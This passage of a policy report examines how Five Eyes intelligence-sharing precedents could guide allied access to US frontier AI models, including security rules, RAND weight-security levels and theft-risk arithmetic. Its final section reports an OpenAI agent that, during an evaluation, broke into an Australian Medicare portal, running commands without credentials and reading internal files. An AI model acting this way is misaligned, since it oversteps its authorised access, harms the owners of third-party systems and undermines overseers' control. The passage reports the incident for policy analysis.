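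The September request to withhold models came within about a month of the Sydney meeting. The UK government published the *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) as a policy paper and describes it as a summary of the meeting. Britain could have complained that the request went against the spirit of the communiqué, but would have struggled to show a breach, since the ministers had set no deadline and named no recipient. They had also discussed which model characteristics might require extra government scrutiny, so the communiqué offers some support for a review.

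The ministers who met in Sydney also do not make the decisions in Washington, where the NSA director decides which models are covered and the National Cyber Director's office made the request about AISI. Officials who sign an agreement between two signals intelligence agencies can also carry it out, but a commitment by interior ministers has to pass through other parts of the US government before it reaches a company.

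### The joint warning of June 2026

In a joint statement two months earlier, the Five Eyes cyber agencies had predicted that frontier models would fundamentally change cyber attack and defence. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the statement on 23 June, and NDTV's *The Timeline Is Months* quotes it at length. The agencies explained that timing matters so much because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation. They told boards and senior executives to check that their defences worked in real incidents as well as on paper, and advised them to use AI deliberately to strengthen security, rather than only to improve efficiency.

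NDTV attributes the warning to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, a group of watchdog bodies, but the version the NSA published carries the names of the cyber agencies. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* summarises it as a warning about AI that could take down governments and businesses within months. The quoted passages predict a rapid change in capabilities, but not the fall of any government.

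The statement appeared shortly after the export controls on Anthropic's models. The Decoder notes that American intelligence agencies had received those models early and that Anthropic employees were working with the NSA. So four of the five governments were urging organisations at home to use AI for defence while those organisations could not use some of the strongest defensive models. The Five Eyes channel had worked well for agreeing on the threat, but it did not give the agencies authority over who received the models.

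### Memoranda with AI companies

Companies can at least promise access to models they own. Britain has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and according to Merchant, each commits the company to deploying AI within government. She considers them stronger than Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, which covers safety work, economic data sharing and forecasts of infrastructure needs. But the British memoranda only partly cover providing models for secure government work, and they do not cover access for the wider economy.

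A memorandum of understanding normally records intentions and is not legally binding. OpenAI's November 2026 memorandum with Chile, for example, is non-binding, specifies no investment and leaves the details of civil servant training and start-up support until later, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*. Chile is far outside the Five Eyes, so a memorandum with a leading developer does not by itself put a state in an inner circle.

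A company still has reasons to keep a promise that no court will enforce. Governments are large customers and regulate its other business, and a developer that broke its promise to one would find it harder to sell to others. These reasons may be enough when the dispute is about price or place in a queue. They are much weaker when the company's own government asks it to withhold a model, as Britain found in September despite its memorandum with Anthropic.

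A procurement contract would be firmer than a memorandum. It could specify the model, capacity and delivery date, and entitle the customer to compensation if the company failed to deliver. But suppliers commonly exclude liability when a government order prevents delivery, and a contract with Anthropic would not bind the NSA.

### Merchant's three layers

In August 2026, Merchant argued that Australia should manage its dependence on American AI, and proposed that it seek separate promises from the American government, the developers and the cloud companies. Her proposal is the most complete answer so far to the problem of divided control, although she designed it for Australia alone.

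**Government to government.** Australia would complete a technology prosperity deal that names access to frontier AI as a shared priority and exempts Australia from export controls on frontier models. She cites AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, as a precedent. Under it, the United States certified that Australia's export controls were comparable to its own, which made Australia eligible for defence trade without licences. She argues the same trust could cover AI models.

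Australia would negotiate memoranda with all three leading American developers. The government would get capability parity, including models it could run in classified facilities. Australian businesses would get the same treatment as American ones and a price cap.

**Domestic inference.** American cloud companies want land, electricity and planning approval for data centres in Australia. In return, they would commit to reserving computing capacity for sensitive work, keeping it running and charging agreed prices. Australia has already published expectations for data centre developers, and Microsoft has signed a memorandum that aligns with them. The expectations do not yet cover capacity, continuity or price for sensitive uses. Merchant would add all three as the government turns the expectations into mandatory standards.

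A partnership in Australia shows why a promise covering only one layer would not be enough. The Australian company NEXTDC has an A$7 billion agreement with OpenAI, under which OpenAI's models run in an Australian-owned facility on Microsoft's cloud infrastructure. NEXTDC can promise only the building, so the service also depends on OpenAI to provide the model, Microsoft to run the servers and the US government to allow both.

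The export-control exemption would close the most obvious gap if it covered Australian nationals as well as deliveries to Australia, since the June restrictions also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. But the exemption would not have prevented the September request to withhold models from AISI, which was not a licensing decision. To rule out such requests, the United States would have to promise not to press companies informally to exclude the partner. That promise would be hard to check, because a company that wanted to please the White House might describe a delay as its own commercial choice.

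The memoranda would reduce the developers' freedom to serve Australia last, but would still depend on the first layer, because a company cannot promise to disobey its government. The third layer has the clearest sanction, since Australia can refuse approval or a grid connection if a cloud company rejects its terms. But the cloud company often does not own the model, so Australia could have guaranteed servers and no new models to run on them.

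An agreement could also borrow the UKUSA rule that parties give notice when they withhold methods. If Washington had to tell a partner that it was delaying a model, and roughly what the model could do, the partner could at least prepare its defences. The United States would keep its power to refuse, so this would be much easier to obtain than guaranteed access.

Merchant writes that a signed agreement is "only as durable as the interest sustaining it", but she argues that the three layers would tie the two countries together so visibly that cutting Australia off would be politically damaging. Britain offers a partial test of this argument. It had a prosperity deal, memoranda with three developers and a testing partnership with the US government, yet the White House still asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's testing body. Washington reportedly withdrew the request within weeks.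 Britain's ties may have contributed, but no published account gives the reason, and the administration was also softening its general opposition to safety rules at the time.

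## What partners give in return

If an access agreement lasts only as long as the interest behind it, as Merchant argues, a partner's best protection is to supply something the United States would miss. The smaller Five Eyes members have done this for decades, mostly in kind, by providing listening sites, coverage of their own regions and skilled staff.

### Listening sites and regional coverage

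Much of what the smaller partners contribute depends on where they are. A satellite in a fixed position above the Indian Ocean is below the horizon for most of the United States, so its operator needs a ground station elsewhere. The NSA and GCHQ share RAF Menwith Hill, a British base in North Yorkshire, for satellite communications, interception and missile warning.

Partners also run their own stations. Australia's station at Shoal Bay, near Darwin, monitored Indonesian satellite communications and became a major source of intelligence on the Indonesian military's part in the violence in East Timor in 1999. The United States could in principle have monitored Indonesia on its own, but it would have needed a site nearby and people who knew the region.

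### Pine Gap

The best-known joint site is Pine Gap, about 18 km south-west of Alice Springs in central Australia. It is a ground station for American intelligence satellites. The CIA, the NSA, the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs US spy satellites) and the Australian Signals Directorate take part in its work.

In his *Ministerial Statement* to Parliament, Christopher Pyne (2019), then Australia's defence minister, said the base dates from 1967 and now collects intelligence on terrorism, weapons proliferation and foreign weapons development. It also helps to check compliance with arms control agreements, and has provided warning of missile launches since another site, Nurrungar, closed in 1999. About half the staff are Australian. Some of them hold key decision-making positions and take a direct part in operations and tasking (choosing what the base collects).

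Australia receives intelligence from Pine Gap and, less directly, American military protection. Pyne recalled Prime Minister Bob Hawke's 1984 argument that Australia should not claim the protection of American nuclear weapons without contributing to their effectiveness. Hosting the base is a large part of that contribution.

Australia's control over the site rests on a policy called "full knowledge and concurrence". Full knowledge means a detailed understanding of every foreign capability on Australian soil. Concurrence means that Australia approves the purpose of each capability, though not each use of it. As Pyne described the practice, the United States must:

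- consult Australia about any new purpose or significant change to an existing one
- brief it on the results
- give notice of major new equipment early enough for Australia to object or ask questions.

Australia can also withdraw its agreement. A later defence minister, Richard Marles, confirmed in an interview that this oversight is limited. He said Australia knows the objectives of the capabilities it hosts, but that the doctrine is "not about the specifics of any given task" (Australian Department of Defence, *Greg Jennett, ABC News24, Afternoon Briefing*, 2023).

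Critics consider this control weaker than ministers suggest. Declassified Australia's *The Myth of a ‘Joint’ Pine Gap* (2026) calls the doctrine "a fudge" and recalls that nobody in Washington told the prime minister about a nuclear alert that probably involved American bases in Australia. Nautilus Institute's *Hiding from the Light* argues that the Australian government has never acknowledged the base's full role in nuclear war or its resulting status as a nuclear target. Even the Australian Parliament's treaties committee had to ask for access to the site and for enough information to judge whether the arrangement served the national interest. The official account and the criticism can both be true, because Australians can be involved in the station's daily work while the United States keeps the decisions that matter most in a crisis.

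A data centre that an American AI company leases in Australia would give the host much less than Pine Gap does. No Australian official would help decide what the company trains there, and Australia would have no automatic claim on the finished model. But Australia could ask for terms similar to full knowledge and concurrence. Under those terms, for instance, the company would have to report a switch from inference to training and brief officials on any dangerous abilities in a new model.

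### How unequal the exchange is

Most figures on what the partners exchange come from leaks, and they show that the smaller partners receive far more than they give. In August 2013 the Guardian reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had paid GCHQ about £100 million over three years. Part of the money went to GCHQ's programme for collecting internet traffic, and £15.5 million went to its station at Bude in Cornwall, near the landing points of transatlantic cables. According to the same documents, 60% of Britain's high-value intelligence came from NSA reports or collection. GCHQ's managers worried about how much they contributed, and according to one briefing the agency "must pull its weight and be seen to pull its weight".

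Michael Cullen and Patsy Reddy reviewed New Zealand's intelligence agencies for the government in 2016. They found in *Intelligence and Security in a Free Society* that the GCSB received 99 reports from its partners for every one it made available to them. Canadian officials have long described their country as a net importer of intelligence. But in an internal paper from April 2013, leaked by Snowden, the NSA credited Canada with access to places the United States could not reach and with opening covert sites at the NSA's request.

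The ratio of reports somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because one report on a place that nobody else covers may be worth more than dozens on a well-watched one. The largest partner can also pay a smaller one, as the United States did when it funded GCHQ to expand collection whose results they would share. No member has lost its place because of inequality on this scale, so an AI partner would not need to match American spending.

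### Three tests of a contribution

Merchant proposes three tests for whether an asset gives a country bargaining power over AI. The asset must be critical, so that other parts of the AI supply chain stop working without it; hard to substitute, so that the United States cannot redesign the technology to do without it; and scarce, so that few other countries can supply it. She applies the tests to minerals, computing sites and model testing. Intelligence on adversaries' AI, which she treats as part of testing, deserves a separate row.

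| Contribution | Critical? | Hard to substitute? | Scarce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical minerals | Yes, once processed | Yes, in the near term | Only two rare earths so far; gallium if Australia adds a second plant |
| Computing sites and energy | Yes, for training and inference | Yes | No for inference; possibly for training |
| Model testing | Yes, for judging security risks | Yes, although the tester need not be an ally | No for general testing; more so for classified work |
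| Intelligence on adversaries' AI | Not for building models, but useful in deciding whom to supply | Yes, where the ally has unique access | Probably, though the evidence is secret |

### Critical minerals

AI hardware needs rare earths for magnets, gallium and germanium for semiconductors, and lithium for batteries. The United States imports all of its supply of 12 critical minerals and more than half of its supply of 28 others. It mainly needs processed material, because China dominates the processing of ore into high-purity chemicals. China can cut off exports, as it did with gallium in December 2024, or flood the market to bankrupt its competitors.

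An ally's share of supply from outside China therefore measures its weight better than its share of the world total does. The next table gives Merchant's projections for gallium in 2028–29 and for the rest in 2030.

| Processed mineral | China's share of world supply | Australia's projected share outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Neodymium and praseodymium | 60–70% in 2030 | About 68% |
| Dysprosium and terbium | About 91% in 2030 | About 40% of the output that producers disclose |
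| Gallium | About 98% of current primary production | About 32%, or 55% with a second plant |
| Lithium | About 60% of current refining | About 14%, against 62% for Chile and Argentina together |

Merchant concludes that only neodymium and praseodymium, which are used in magnets, would give Australia real bargaining power. Gallium could too if the American aluminium company Alcoa builds a plant at Pinjarra in Western Australia as well as the one planned at Wagerup. A mine to supply the Pinjarra plant would need approval first.

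The projections assume that every announced project opens on time and runs at full capacity, but mining projects often don't. The 68% includes output from Australian-owned companies as well as Australian ore, so the Australian government may not control all of it.

Australia has already used some of this bargaining power. Merchant infers that its minerals helped bring it into negotiations on a technology deal, but that deal was still unfinished in August 2026, and Australia had not yet received any promise on AI in return.

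### Model testing

A second government's tests strengthen the evidence and can catch what the first set missed, especially when the testers use different methods. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each ran its own tests of the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyber security and software development.

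Britain has by far the most to offer. Merchant puts the annual budget of its AISI at £66 million (A$132 million). Canada's institute has C$10 million (A$11 million) and Australia's has A$7.5 million, so AISI's budget is about 12 times Canada's and nearly 18 times Australia's.

Testing meets the first of Merchant's criteria because the US government wants to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical or biological weapon. But general testing is no longer scarce. Ten governments belong to an international network of testing bodies, and British companies that check AI systems earned about £1 billion in 2024. The United States also has its own testing centre, which works with its security agencies.

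Merchant therefore advises the Australian institute to specialise in classified work on national security risks, where few foreign testers have the clearances and links to American systems. The institute could draw on the Australian Signals Directorate, which is spending A$9.9 billion over ten years to expand its cyber capabilities. Testing whether a model can attack and defend networks requires much the same skills as doing so.

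The United States Studies Centre suggests that allied institutes and other independent experts could also examine disputed claims about a model's safeguards and recommend extra ones, so that the government could restrict a model only where the evidence justified it. The June export controls, for example, arose from a disagreement between the White House and Anthropic about how easily users could get around the safeguards on the company's newest models. Such reviews would help the United States if the White House wanted a second opinion, but the September request to withhold models from AISI suggests that it does not always want one.

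### Intelligence on adversaries' AI

The United States has reason to want help judging foreign AI because the progress of Chinese and Japanese developers reportedly surprised its intelligence agencies. An ally might intercept discussions about a Chinese laboratory's progress, or learn how a hostile state uses a model that anyone can download. Merchant proposes that Australia lead a Five Eyes group that would jointly test major open-weight models and combine the results with secret intelligence. She believes Australia is suited to the role because of its knowledge of China and ties to Southeast Asia.

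This contribution fits the Five Eyes model best because it uses existing channels and agencies, but that also makes it hard to trade for model access. UKUSA already commits the partners to exchange signals intelligence routinely, so Australia could not withhold intercepts about Chinese AI without damaging an arrangement in which it receives far more than it gives. Joint testing of foreign models would be new work, so it would be easier to include in a separate bargain.

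### Hosting the computers

Large AI data centres need land and, above all, a quick connection to electricity. In Virginia, a grid connection can take four to seven years. Merchant sees an opportunity for Australia, which has plenty of land and sunshine. Among the other Five Eyes partners, only Canada has comparable potential. Britain has expensive electricity and little spare land, and New Zealand generates too little power.

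Hosting inference would not make Australia hard to replace, because American cloud companies have disclosed larger commitments elsewhere, with about US$36.2 billion in India and US$18.1 billion in Japan, against US$16.5 billion in Australia. Hosting training would make it harder to replace, since fewer countries are trusted with that work. A model can develop dangerous abilities during training, so the United States would want a host that could keep spies out. Merchant cites Pine Gap as proof that the United States already trusts Australia with its most sensitive equipment. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* likens training to a fuel refinery and inference to a petrol station, because only the refinery gives its host a critical place in the supply chain.

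Anthropic has shown serious interest in training models in Australia but has not publicly committed to a training centre there. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked to meet the Australian treasurer in April 2026 to discuss barriers to AI training, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026). w.media's *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic sought a campus of more than 1.4 gigawatts, with at least 1 gigawatt running by the end of 2027, according to tender documents obtained by the Australian Financial Review. Citing the same newspaper, the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Anthropic готова потратить миллиарды долларов на ЦОД в Австралии* adds that Anthropic wanted Australia as its second training base, alongside the United States. That claim came from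 unnamed sources, and the tender did not specify what the computers were for.

In September Anthropic signed its first Australian lease, at the planned Western Downs Digital Park in Queensland. The site may not be for training, since *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a Reuters report in which one source said it was for inference. After the American elections in November, HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, a partly machine-written digest of press reports, still listed Australia among a handful of countries Anthropic was considering for a second training location.

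Copyright is the main legal obstacle. Australian law does not let companies train models on protected works without permission. *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said it could not build a training centre under the current rules, and that Anthropic would tie its investment to clear copyright rules, according to a Treasury briefing. Leaked government slides described two options that would allow training unless the owner of a work opted out. Ministers deny that they are weakening copyright. If they did change the law to attract a training centre, Australia would be making a concession to the companies to get them to accept its contribution.

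The Queensland site has also met strong local resistance. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* reports that 595 of nearly 600 public submissions opposed it or asked for a delay, mostly over water, electricity, noise, roads and housing. On 30 November the state government told the local council to pause its decision for 60 business days, which pushes it into 2027. *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (Constantin, 2026) puts the project's value at about A$32 billion and its computing load at 1.44 gigawatts, close to the 1.6 gigawatts of all Australia's operating data centres. The problem of divided control described in Section 3 therefore exists on the ally's side too, because a state government could delay or refuse a training site that Canberra had promised Washington.

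### Bargaining without a threat

Merchant argues that a close ally should not threaten to withhold anything. Such a threat might benefit a state that keeps its options open between the United States and China, but Australia's assets are valuable because the United States can rely on them, and a threat would destroy that reliance. She calls the alternative "cooperative leverage". The more the American supply chain depends on Australia, the more the United States gains by keeping Australia capable and close. Her main precedent is AUKUS, which gave Australia access to advanced American defence technology after Australia had hosted American forces and shared intelligence for decades.

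One objection is that the United States would get the minerals and the training sites however it treated Australia. Merchant strengthens this objection when she writes that the United States must be confident that a host will not use its legal power over a site against American interests. Australia would then win a site partly by giving up the use of that power, which is the strongest leverage the site could provide.

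HeadTopics' *Defence Report Accuses Big Tech of Using National Security* describes a disagreement about how much hosting would help, between two specialists who both have connections to interested parties. Michael Shoebridge, a former senior intelligence official, wrote a report for the Australian Recording Industry Association, which opposes weaker copyright. He argues that Australian agencies can already buy advanced AI, and that training American-owned models locally would leave them customers rather than owners. David Wroe, of Good Ancestors, an organisation that has received philanthropic funds with ties to Anthropic, replies that Australia would have much more leverage to demand access if it helped build the models. Shoebridge is right about ownership, but a host can have influence over a model it does not own. Wroe has yet to explain how hosting for a company would restrain the US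 government, which can block that company's exports.

Cooperative leverage works best when cutting off a partner automatically damages what the partner supplies. If Washington stops AISI from seeing a model, it immediately loses AISI's findings on that model, without any threat from Britain. Gallium shipments and a leased data centre would continue unless Australia chose to interrupt them. Testing therefore creates the more natural tie, but it is easier to replace than minerals, and the September request shows that the tie is weak when the United States can do its own tests.

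The United States can also trust an ally that keeps a right to refuse. It built Pine Gap, one of its most important intelligence stations, in Australia, which reserves the right to withdraw its agreement. Merchant's proposed conditions on planning approvals and grid connections are also a form of withholding, though they apply to companies rather than to the US government.

Australia can set such conditions most easily before construction starts, although the company can still go elsewhere at that point, and The Strategist names Canada and Japan as possible alternatives. After construction, the company has expensive equipment in Australia and cannot easily leave, but Australia would damage its reputation as a reliable host by demanding new terms. An Australian government that wants model access in return for a training site would therefore need to write that access into the original approval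 and get a matching promise from the US government before construction starts.

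## Common security rules as a condition of access

A supplier will hesitate to share secrets with a partner that cannot keep them, however much the partner contributes. UKUSA members follow common security rules so that their agencies can share by default, without checking each other's security every time. An AI supplier would want similar assurance before giving an ally a restricted model, but it would be protecting a tool that thousands of people might use at once and that a rival could imitate without stealing any files.

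### The rules of 1946

The security appendix in NSA's release is ten pages long, three more than the agreement it belongs to. Each signals intelligence board could word its own regulations as long as they matched the common text. It had to send them to the other board before issuing them, so that both would interpret the rules the same way.

Officials could see intercepts only if their jobs required it and they had been "indoctrinated", which included learning the source of the intelligence. Everyone who worked in signals intelligence had to pass a special security enquiry, as did most of the people who received the results. Each board kept a complete list of the indoctrinated people in its own government. It told the other board which departments received the material and roughly how many people in each had access, but did not have to name them. The duty of secrecy had no time limit. Even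 if a newspaper printed the information, officials had to stay silent until they received formal notice that they could speak.

The appendix also divided intelligence into compartments. Intelligence from decrypted messages was Top Secret and had the code word CREAM, while the results of traffic analysis were Secret and had the code word IVORY. Every sheet of paper had to carry the right code word. In wartime the boards could divide the material further, so that a front-line unit could receive less sensitive items without learning about the rest. A similar appendix between the United States and Canada used three numbered categories, which the two countries assigned by agreement.

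Under originator control, whoever produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may receive it. An early form of this rule appears in the appendix on "collateral" material, which is information from other sources, such as captured documents. If the material did not bear directly on foreign communications, a board could pass it to the other side only if the ministry that had supplied it, or was responsible for it, did not object. Under a similar principle in the main agreement, neither side could deal with a third party on signals intelligence until the other had agreed, so an agency could share intelligence with its partner and still control who else received it.

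The 1946 appendices did not explicitly require either side to tell the other about a leak, but they created a channel for doing so. Each side posted a senior official to the other's country to control all signals intelligence liaison there. Liaison officials normally had unrestricted access to the parts of the host's agencies that produced the intelligence, apart from some general files. This access meant that a partner could notice careless handling for itself. The partners also revised the rules with experience, and NSA's release page includes a revised security appendix from July 1959.

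### Australia loses and regains access

Australia lost access to American secrets because of a leak before it became a full member of the Five Eyes. In the late 1940s, American and British codebreakers working on a project later known as Venona read parts of old Soviet intelligence messages. Messages between Moscow and Canberra showed that Soviet intelligence had obtained secret papers from Australia's Department of External Affairs, including British studies of post-war strategy.

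The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, flew to Australia in February 1948 to warn the prime minister, Ben Chifley. The British at first gave a false explanation of how they knew, to protect the codebreaking. This made the warning less convincing to the Australians, who had to find the culprits without seeing the best evidence against them. The United States stopped sending Australia classified information in mid-1948.

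Chifley established the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) in March 1949, with help from MI5. One of its first tasks was to investigate the Soviet network. The United States resumed sharing information with Australia in stages over the following years, and Australia became a full participant in UKUSA in 1956.

Australia probably had to create ASIO to regain access, but that may not have been enough. A conservative government that Washington trusted more took office in December 1949, and the Korean War, which began six months later, gave the United States another reason to want close allies in the Pacific. The case is stronger evidence of how a supplier punishes poor security. Washington cut off the whole country because of leaks from one ministry, even though the stolen papers were largely British. An AI supplier might do the same if one careless department lost a model's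 weights. An ally would then need to secure every organization that uses the model, because its cyber agency could lose access through another organization's mistake.

### Delisle and Snowden

Later breaches did not end anyone's membership. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer in Halifax, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in 2007 and offered to sell secrets. His job gave him access to Stone Ghost, the five countries' network for sharing defence intelligence, and for more than four years he copied material and passed it to Russia for about C$3,000 a month. Canadian police arrested him in January 2012 after a tip from the FBI. He pleaded guilty, and in 2013 a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Canada tightened its security and stayed in the Five Eyes.

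A few months after that sentence, Edward Snowden gave journalists a huge collection of files he had taken while working as an NSA contractor in Hawaii, many of which belonged to the other Five Eyes countries. That August, a British official told the High Court in London that a hard drive seized from the partner of one of the journalists held about 58,000 highly classified British documents. The revelations angered allied governments and the public, but the Five Eyes partnership continued.

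All members follow the same rules, but only the largest can enforce them by withdrawing access. After Britain lost many secrets through an American failure, it could not realistically have punished the United States as the United States had punished Australia in 1948. Britain relied on the NSA for most of its high-value intelligence, so cutting the exchange would have hurt Britain most.

Delisle and Snowden both had clearances, so vetting failed to stop either of them. Compartments can limit what such a person takes, but they work poorly against someone who administers the computers, as Snowden did. AI companies have the same problem with engineers who maintain the systems that hold model weights. In addition to background checks, the companies would need technical limits on copying, such as a rule that two people must approve any transfer.

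### Applying the rules to AI

Of the Five Eyes security rules, personnel vetting is the easiest to apply to AI access. Allied governments already clear people for secret work, and the UKUSA partners relied on each other's checks. If an AI supplier recognised allied clearances, a cleared Australian analyst could use a restricted model on the same terms as a cleared American. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models restricted access by nationality, regardless of clearance.

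The lists of indoctrinated people resemble the customer checks that AI companies run before admitting an organisation to a restricted programme. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can see much more than the 1946 boards told each other, including which accounts are active and possibly what their users ask. An allied cyber agency may not want an American company to know which weaknesses it is investigating. The 1946 compromise could work here too. The agency would keep the names and give the company a list of approved departments, an approximate number of users and a promise to investigate any account the company flagged.

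Compartments would separate versions of a model by the harm they could do. Most officials need only a general model with its normal safeguards, while a small group of cyber specialists might use one that helps find and exploit software flaws. Leaked passwords for the general model would then not expose the more dangerous one. The supplier would need to agree on the boundaries with its partners, as the 1946 boards did, or each company would draw them differently.

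Originator control is much harder to apply because it is unclear who originates an answer. The company built the model, the ally may have supplied secret data, and an analyst wrote the request. If the company controlled every output, an allied agency would need permission to send a hospital a fix for a flaw in the hospital's own software. A more workable rule would leave the ally in control of answers based on its own data. The supplier could still restrict the few kinds of output that could harm others or help a rival, such as working attack code or large collections of answers that could train a copycat model.

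Suppliers have not agreed on common rules of this kind even for outside testers, a small and expert group. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* highlights the finding by Hurel and colleagues that access varies enormously between countries, companies and bilateral deals, and that there is no agreed vocabulary for it. An ally could meet one developer's conditions in full and still have to start again with the next. The researchers' first recommendation is not to let security concerns impede safety-critical work, so they want common rules partly to make access easier. UKUSA is a precedent for this, since its partners wrote strict rules in order to share more.

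An ally can also do security work for the supplier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work in which the institute's specialists look for vulnerabilities in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems and help strengthen their safeguards. An ally that does this has a better claim to be treated as part of a common security system than one that only fills in a supplier's forms.

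### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The scale defines each level by the strongest attack a developer could probably stop. The budgets in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Typical operation |
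|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, US$1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, US$10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, US$1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, US$10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, US$1 billion |

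The scale allows a condition of access that a partner could know in advance, such as SL4 for any site that holds the weights of a restricted cyber model. Such a condition would be demanding. Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could reach SL5 at the time, and that reaching it would take help from national security agencies.

Developers mostly report on their own security. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state operations. That would put the company around SL3, though short of it on insider threats. A supplier at that level could hardly demand SL4 from its allies while keeping its own copies in weaker facilities. UKUSA required both sides to meet the same standard, which avoided this problem on paper.

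Allied governments have long guarded secrets against foreign spies, so a classified facility might protect model weights better than a commercial data centre. But approval to store Top Secret documents does not show that a site can protect weights, because running a model requires many connected chips and regular updates from the supplier. Insiders can also steal from classified sites, as the Canadian naval officer Jeffrey Delisle did when he copied secrets for Russia inside a military intelligence centre.

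Common rules would have to cover the rest of the AI system as well as the model weights, but the RAND scale covers mainly the weights. RUSI (2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which adds a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. A partner could keep the weights secure and still leak its own secrets through a badly designed interface, or let staff remove the filters.

Someone must also check that developers and partners comply. A separate study by RAND sets out four ways to do this for developers:

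- The government could enforce standards on high-risk developers.
- It could authorise developers for federal use, so that only those with adequate security could sell to federal agencies.
- An industry consortium could certify firms that comply.
- Companies could regulate themselves, with the government helping to write standards and sharing intelligence and technical expertise.

Under self-regulation, allies would have to trust each company's account of its own security. Government enforcement would give them the most reliable assurance, but it would require powers that the June 2026 executive order does not provide. Federal authorisation looks more practical for an allied arrangement. Allied governments could recognise American approvals, and the United States could recognise equivalent allied ones, much as it accepted Australia's export controls under AUKUS.

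### How risk grows with the number of copies

Each additional site that holds the weights gives a thief another target. Suppose that every site has the same yearly chance *p* of losing them, and that thefts at different sites are independent. The chance that one site avoids theft is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* sites avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

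1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 4.9% across five sites and 13.1% across 14. The 1% is illustrative, since nobody knows the true figure. The table also gives the five-year result and two variations.

| Sites | Yearly chance at each site | At least one theft in one year | At least one theft in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% | 22.2% |
| 14 | 1% | 13.1% | 50.5% |
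| 5, one of them weak | 5% at the weak site, 1% at the others | 8.7% | 36.7% |
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 6.8% |

In this example, fourteen well-guarded sites are safer than five ordinary ones, and a single weak site nearly doubles the risk for a group of five. Strict common standards therefore matter more here than a small membership, although a small group may find it easier to agree on those standards and check that members meet them.

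The formula makes the strong assumption that the risks at each site are independent. If all the sites use the same software, one flaw could let an attacker steal from all of them. But for a given risk at each site, this shared weakness makes a year with at least one theft less likely than the formula suggests. A second theft of the same weights also adds little harm, since the first thief already has a copy that nobody can take back.

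The added risk depends on how many sites already hold the weights, and a developer may already run its model in many data centres. If each site has an independent 1% chance of a breach each year, adding one allied site to 14 existing ones raises the yearly chance of at least one breach from 13.1% to 14.0%. The supplier might reasonably accept that increase if the allied site were at least as secure as its own.

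None of this applies to remote access, which is how most allies would use a frontier model. The weights stay where they are, so adding partners does not increase *n*. The main dangers are that someone steals a login, that an authorised user misuses the model, or that a rival collects enough answers to train an imitation. These risks depend on the number of accounts, how many queries each is allowed and how well the supplier watches for suspicious patterns. The supplier can also limit the damage by closing a misused account.

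Even perfect security would protect a capability for only a limited time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models actors who compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. After a frontier developer demonstrates a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, and the gap widens between demand for the capability and the access that authorities will tolerate. The framework is stylised and does not predict how fast costs will fall for any particular model, but it suggests that security conditions for an AI model should have an expiry or review date, unlike the secrecy rules of 1946. Otherwise, strict controls on an old model would still burden partners after adversaries had built something similar.

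### Reporting an incident: the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government data portal. The American supplier's own system caused the breach, and Australia had not leaked anything of OpenAI's. The case therefore raises the question of whether an ally can expect the supplier to follow security rules too.

During an internal evaluation, OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server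 without an account or password, and it read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

The breach happened on 18 June US time, early on 19 June in eastern Australia. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, in a review of its models' unintended actions. The company notified Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 30 days after the discovery. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister but did not mention the breach. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that others in the company knew about it but Altman did not.

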